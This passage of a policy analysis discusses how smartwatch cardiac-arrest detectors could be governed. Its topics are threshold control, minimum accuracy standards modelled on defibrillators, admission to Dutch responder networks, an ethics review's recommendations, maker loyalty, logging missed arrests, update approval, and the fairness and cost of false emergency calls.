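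Wearers are well placed to choose how loud an alarm should be or which relative to message, but not to set the threshold at which the device acts. Other people bear much of the consequences, and nobody can learn the right setting from their own cardiac arrests. If wearers did set the threshold, the maker could also blame a missed arrest on their choice.

Control by a doctor suits people at high risk, whom Google now excludes. A doctor could give them a more sensitive setting or decide they need an implanted defibrillator instead. But a prescription would not help people with undiagnosed heart disease, and doctors were slow to reprogram implanted defibrillators even after trials had shown better settings.

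### A minimum standard, on the model of defibrillators

In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended minimum performance figures for the software that decides whether an automated external defibrillator should give a shock. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, a recent engineering study, still uses them. The table shows these figures alongside results from 285 patients treated by Paris fire crews, reported in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024).

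| Rhythm | Correct decision | Recommended minimum | Result in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 94.9% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Over 75% | No separate figure |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% |
| No electrical activity | No shock | Over 95% | 99.7% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 99.3% |

The minimums are stricter for correctly withholding a shock than for correctly giving one. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* explains that an unnecessary shock can itself cause a cardiac arrest, although poor sensitivity also causes deaths by delaying needed shocks. The figures are only recommendations, but they influence what reaches the market. Innolitics' *Lifeline/ReviveR DDU-100*, a summary of an FDA approval, reports that the maker tested its software against them.

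A regulator could not simply copy these percentages for a watch. A defibrillator analyses the heart of someone who has already collapsed, whereas a watch monitors healthy people for years. If each watch had a specificity of 99 percent per day, a million watches would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. A standard for watches should therefore limit the number of false calls per year of wear.

It should also specify how many tests a maker must run. The perfect score for normal rhythms in Paris comes from only 16 analyses, so the true figure could be as low as about 80 percent. Test conditions matter just as much. According to EMJ's *Google’s AI Smartwatch Detects Cardiac Arrest with High Accuracy*, Google's watch detected 72 percent of lost pulses in people who were already motionless but only 53 percent in simulated collapses. The watch would meet a 70 percent requirement only in the first test.

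The Paris study also shows why a standard should cover the whole sequence of decisions. During chest compressions, which distort the signal, the software's first analysis correctly advised against a shock in only 86.5 percent of recordings with no electrical activity. If that analysis advised a shock, the device prompted the crew to pause and checked again, and the two steps together made no mistakes when there was no electrical activity. A watch's check-in does the same job, so a regulator should count the calls the watch still makes after it, including those at night.

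A minimum would not prevent every harmful update. If the regulator required at least 60 percent sensitivity, the maker in the example could lower its detector's sensitivity from 67 to 60 percent and still comply.

### Admission to the Dutch responder network

An emergency system could set its own terms that devices must meet before they can contact it. Three Dutch research projects plan to link wrist devices to ambulance dispatchers and the HartslagNu volunteer network, but none has published a full set of these terms.

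HEART-SAFE has the most open design. The project's paper, *Smartwatch based automatic detection of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Schober, van den Beuken and colleagues, 2022), describes a detection algorithm with public source code and an interface that could work with many brands of watch. If nobody cancels the alarm, the system alerts dispatchers and volunteers and sends them the location. It could also store the access code for a smart door lock, which would help with the locked doors that volunteers worry about. The BECA project envisages full integration with HartslagNu for any later product. Judith Bonnes, senior author of the DETECT-1b study, said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that the goal is to connect the wristband to dispatchers and volunteers too.

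HEART-SAFE set its own accuracy targets of at least 99 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity, but would accept 90 and 95 percent, respectively, before starting a field test with 10,000 to 25,000 people at risk. Schober and colleagues do not state what period the specificity covers. If it were a day, 95 percent specificity would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day among 20,000 wearers, before any cancellations. Terms for admission would have to specify the period.

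The main advantage of this arrangement is that the emergency system can discover cardiac arrests that a device missed. If an ambulance crew found a registered wearer in cardiac arrest and the watch had sent no alert, staff could ask the maker why. They could also compare products by their false alarms, and if a product often raised them at night, call the wearer back before sending an ambulance. They could require makers to report any new alert threshold and suspend a maker that changed one without telling them.

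Suspending a maker from the scheme would be dangerous if it stopped calls in real emergencies, because wearers would suffer for the maker's conduct. The scheme could instead withdraw the direct link to volunteers but still let the watch call the ordinary emergency number. That would protect wearers but weaken the penalty, since a maker could stay outside the scheme and its watches could keep placing calls.

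Whoever judges the devices should also have no stake in them. Stan, a company that provides technology for volunteer responder systems, is a partner in both HEART-SAFE and BECA. Its expertise is useful for building the link, but a separate public body should decide which rival products may connect to it.

Admission would be less useful if alerting volunteers did not save lives. The HeartRunner trial in the Copenhagen region randomly assigned emergency calls about suspected cardiac arrests to the usual response, with or without volunteers. Alerting volunteers did not improve 30-day survival among the 2,060 cases analysed (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). When volunteers were three to nine minutes away, 13 percent of patients survived with an alert and 14 percent without, a difference that chance could easily explain. But alerts raised the share of patients who received bystander CPR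 from 75 to 86 percent.

The lead researcher, Fredrik Folke, pointed out that ambulances there arrive in about seven minutes, which leaves volunteers little time to make a difference. Somebody had also already called for help in these cases, and most patients received CPR even without an alert. A person whose watch makes the call may be alone, so a volunteer could matter more, particularly where ambulances are slow, but the trial did not test this.

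### Recommendations from the ethics review

For their 2024 ethics review, Eversdijk and colleagues searched three databases for work published up to December 2023. They screened 7,033 articles by title and abstract, read 169 in full and included 43. They sorted the issues under four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly.

They found no literature on the ethics of detecting cardiac arrest with a wearable, so they drew on related subjects such as location tracking in dementia care and contact tracing during the pandemic. Their recommendations are therefore reasoned proposals that nobody had tested on wearers of these devices. Eight of the nine authors also work on BECA, so they know the technology well and have an interest in its success.

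They make four recommendations for design:

- Developers should make the device accurate and reliable, with strong clinical validation and as few false alarms as possible.
- Consent should be "dynamic", so that wearers can keep deciding which data they share, when and with whom.
- The device should collect and store only the data it needs to detect cardiac arrest, a rule known as purpose limitation.
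- Wearers should be able to personalise the device, for example by limiting notifications, and people with less money or technical skill should get help to use it.

Eversdijk and colleagues advised against adding screening for atrial fibrillation for now, on the basis of purpose limitation. Two of the articles they reviewed estimated that screening 10 million people would produce a million false positives. Doctors would have to examine those people, even though a maker might see the screening as a free extra feature.

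In their review, Eversdijk and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations can conflict. Adjustable privacy settings give wearers more control but make the device harder to use for people with little technical experience. Wearers could manage consent through a phone app, but some older people have no smartphone. The researchers suggest a simpler device for them, with privacy settings chosen in advance, which gives up some of the control that dynamic consent was meant to provide.

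Accuracy can also conflict with purpose limitation. Eversdijk and colleagues argue that if a device exists only to detect cardiac arrests, its maker is not allowed to keep data beyond the event without the wearer's permission. But data from an arrest the watch missed looks ordinary until somebody learns of the death, and the maker may have deleted the data by then.

### Publishing the objective and owing loyalty

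A maker could publish what its detector is designed to optimise and how many false emergency calls its engineers would accept to catch one more cardiac arrest. For the changed threshold, that number would show dispatchers and wearers the trade-off the maker had made. One objection is that few buyers would read this information, and those who did might choose the most sensitive watch and leave dispatchers with the extra calls. Publication would therefore be most useful to regulators, emergency services and researchers, who can compare products and question a maker's reasons.

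Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues go further in *AI loyalty* (2020), calling a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises and reveals conflicts of interest and puts its users first, much as a doctor or lawyer must put a client first. They wrote about assistants such as Siri and Alexa, but their tests are easy to apply to health devices. A smartwatch maker would have to remove conflicts where it could, disclose the rest prominently and let users or auditors inspect the detector's goals, so it could not quietly raise the threshold to reduce complaints.

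Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone would work, because companies bury it in terms nobody reads. They also doubt that competition would be enough, since buyers have often preferred low prices and convenience to privacy. The legal routes they consider include passing new legislation, having consumer agencies act against hidden conflicts of interest as deceptive practices, and having courts read a duty of loyalty into every sale. They also want a company's income to depend on whether people use a product, not on what it does for them. A watch sold at a fixed price meets that condition better than one whose maker earns money from the data.

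A device loyal to its wearer can harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant helps its double-booked user by delaying another guest's plane. A maker loyal only to its wearers could program the recorded message to overstate the evidence of an arrest so that an ambulance came sooner. Aguirre and colleagues would require that other people's interests get a minimum weight, and they admit that the law would struggle to define a user's "best interest".

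A workable duty for watches would therefore be narrower. It would forbid the maker from putting its own costs or income ahead of the wearer's survival, but would let it consider dispatchers and their other callers.

### Finding the arrests that a watch missed

Defibrillators already keep the kind of log that investigators would need from a watch. In the Paris study, the devices stored the heart signal, the timing of chest compressions and every decision to advise a shock, so three emergency doctors could judge the rhythm themselves and compare their answers with the software's. They reviewed 3,506 decisions and excluded 362, some because the rhythm was unclear. The lead author works for the maker, so it would be better if outside investigators had open access to such records.

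A watch that kept a log only after raising an alarm would have no record of a cardiac arrest it missed. Its maker could instead have the watch store the last day of sensor data, continuously overwriting older data, and release it only with the wearer's permission or, after a death, to an authorised investigator. This would use memory and battery power. Police might also want the data as evidence after an overdose, so the law would have to limit access. With those limits, the log seems compatible with purpose limitation, because most data would be overwritten within a day.

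A public register could show how often watches fail. One possible model is North Holland's ARREST database, which has recorded every cardiac arrest attended by an ambulance in the province since 2005. It holds more than 40,000 cases, including details such as whether anyone saw the collapse and when help arrived. Staff could also record whether the patient was wearing a watch that detects cardiac arrest and whether it called for help.

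About 340 cardiac arrests among wearers would be enough to estimate real sensitivity to within five percentage points. A million wearers might have that many in a year, but it could take up to about three and a half years if they had arrests a quarter as often as other people. Tourniquet studies cannot provide this evidence.

The main objection is that an ambulance register leaves out people whom nobody finds in time to call an ambulance. Missed alarms harm these people most, so leaving them out would make watches look better than they are. Staff would need to add death records and ask families about watches, which would require a secure way to link identities. Mistaken calls would be easier to count, because every one reaches a dispatcher.

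### Approving changes and guaranteeing support

If threshold changes had needed independent approval, the maker in the example would have had to justify its update before releasing it. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) notes that developers of automated medical systems usually lock the software before use, so that it doesn't keep learning from patients. Locking prevents unplanned changes, but a maker can still replace one locked version with another.

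Requiring approval could delay urgent fixes. If a faulty update caused thousands of mistaken emergency calls, dispatchers could not wait months for a correction. A regulator could let the maker return to the last approved version immediately, and could approve a plan for smaller changes in advance, as the FDA does. The regulator should also require the maker to tell wearers and emergency services about every change.

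Guaranteed support would help users when a company closes or ends a service, as happened to Second Sight's users. A law could require a minimum period of support, several months' notice before support ends, and a clear warning on the watch once it can no longer call for help. It could also require implant makers to deposit their technical documents with a third party and set aside money for continued care.

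These duties would raise prices and could keep small companies out of the market. Deposited software is also of little use without engineers who understand it. For a watch, notice and a working warning may be enough, because the wearer can buy another. An implant is harder to replace, which justifies the greater cost.

### Where recent statements disagree

Published opinions differ on whether wrist detectors are ready for the public. The FDA cleared Google's detector in February 2025. That July, the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute (2025) reported that the technology was not approved in Canada and stressed that real-world tests were needed to prevent needless ambulance calls. Nearly half of the wrist recordings in its study were low quality. EMJ also called for better sensitivity and fewer false positives before widespread use, though people could already buy Google's watch.

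Specialists also emphasise different errors. In *Smart Wristband May Detect Cardiac Arrest, Study Finds*, Cameron Dezfulian, who chairs a programme committee of the American Heart Association, was more impressed by the DETECT wristband's "fairly low frequency of false positives" than by its ability to detect arrests. Yet nine false positives in about 125 hours is more than one a day, which may be tolerable in a hospital but not at home. Eversdijk and colleagues would put sensitivity first and then make specificity as high as possible. Emergency services are divided too. One Colorado sheriff told operators to ignore silent crash calls, while a Manitoba fire chief wants people to keep crash detection on.

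The National Engineering Policy Centre wants human oversight at critical points in any autonomous medical system. For cardiac arrest, only the dispatcher can provide that oversight. The centre excluded home care from its study and said that such care needed further investigation, because systems in the home may run unsupervised.

### Who can afford the watch, and who pays for its mistakes

People who could benefit most from a detector are often the least able to get one. Eversdijk and colleagues list income, age, education and internet access as barriers, and suggest full insurance cover for people with little money, easier apps and a named person to answer questions. But an insurer would probably want to pay for people at high risk, whom Google's feature excludes, so cover would depend on makers first testing their products on these patients.

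Accuracy is also a matter of fairness. Eversdijk and colleagues recommend more varied training data and suggest adjusting the power of a watch's lights so that the sensor receives the same amount of reflected light from dark and light skin. They call this only a partial solution. A regulator or emergency system should therefore require devices to meet a minimum level of performance in each group, not just on average.

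When emergency services cover the cost of errant calls, taxpayers who can't afford a watch help pay for mistakes made by other people's watches. The sums could be modest. If an errant call cost €100 on average, 46,000 calls a year would cost €4.6 million, or €4.60 for each of a million wearers. If crews usually attended and the average cost were €1,000, it would be €46 per wearer.

Charging wearers for each false call would discourage poorer people from switching the feature on. Charging the maker instead would encourage it to improve the detector, but also to raise the threshold for calling and miss more cardiac arrests. A fixed annual fee for each active watch, paid by the maker, would fund the emergency service without giving the maker a reason to reduce calls. The maker might pass the fee on to buyers, so public money or insurance would still have to cover people who could not pay.
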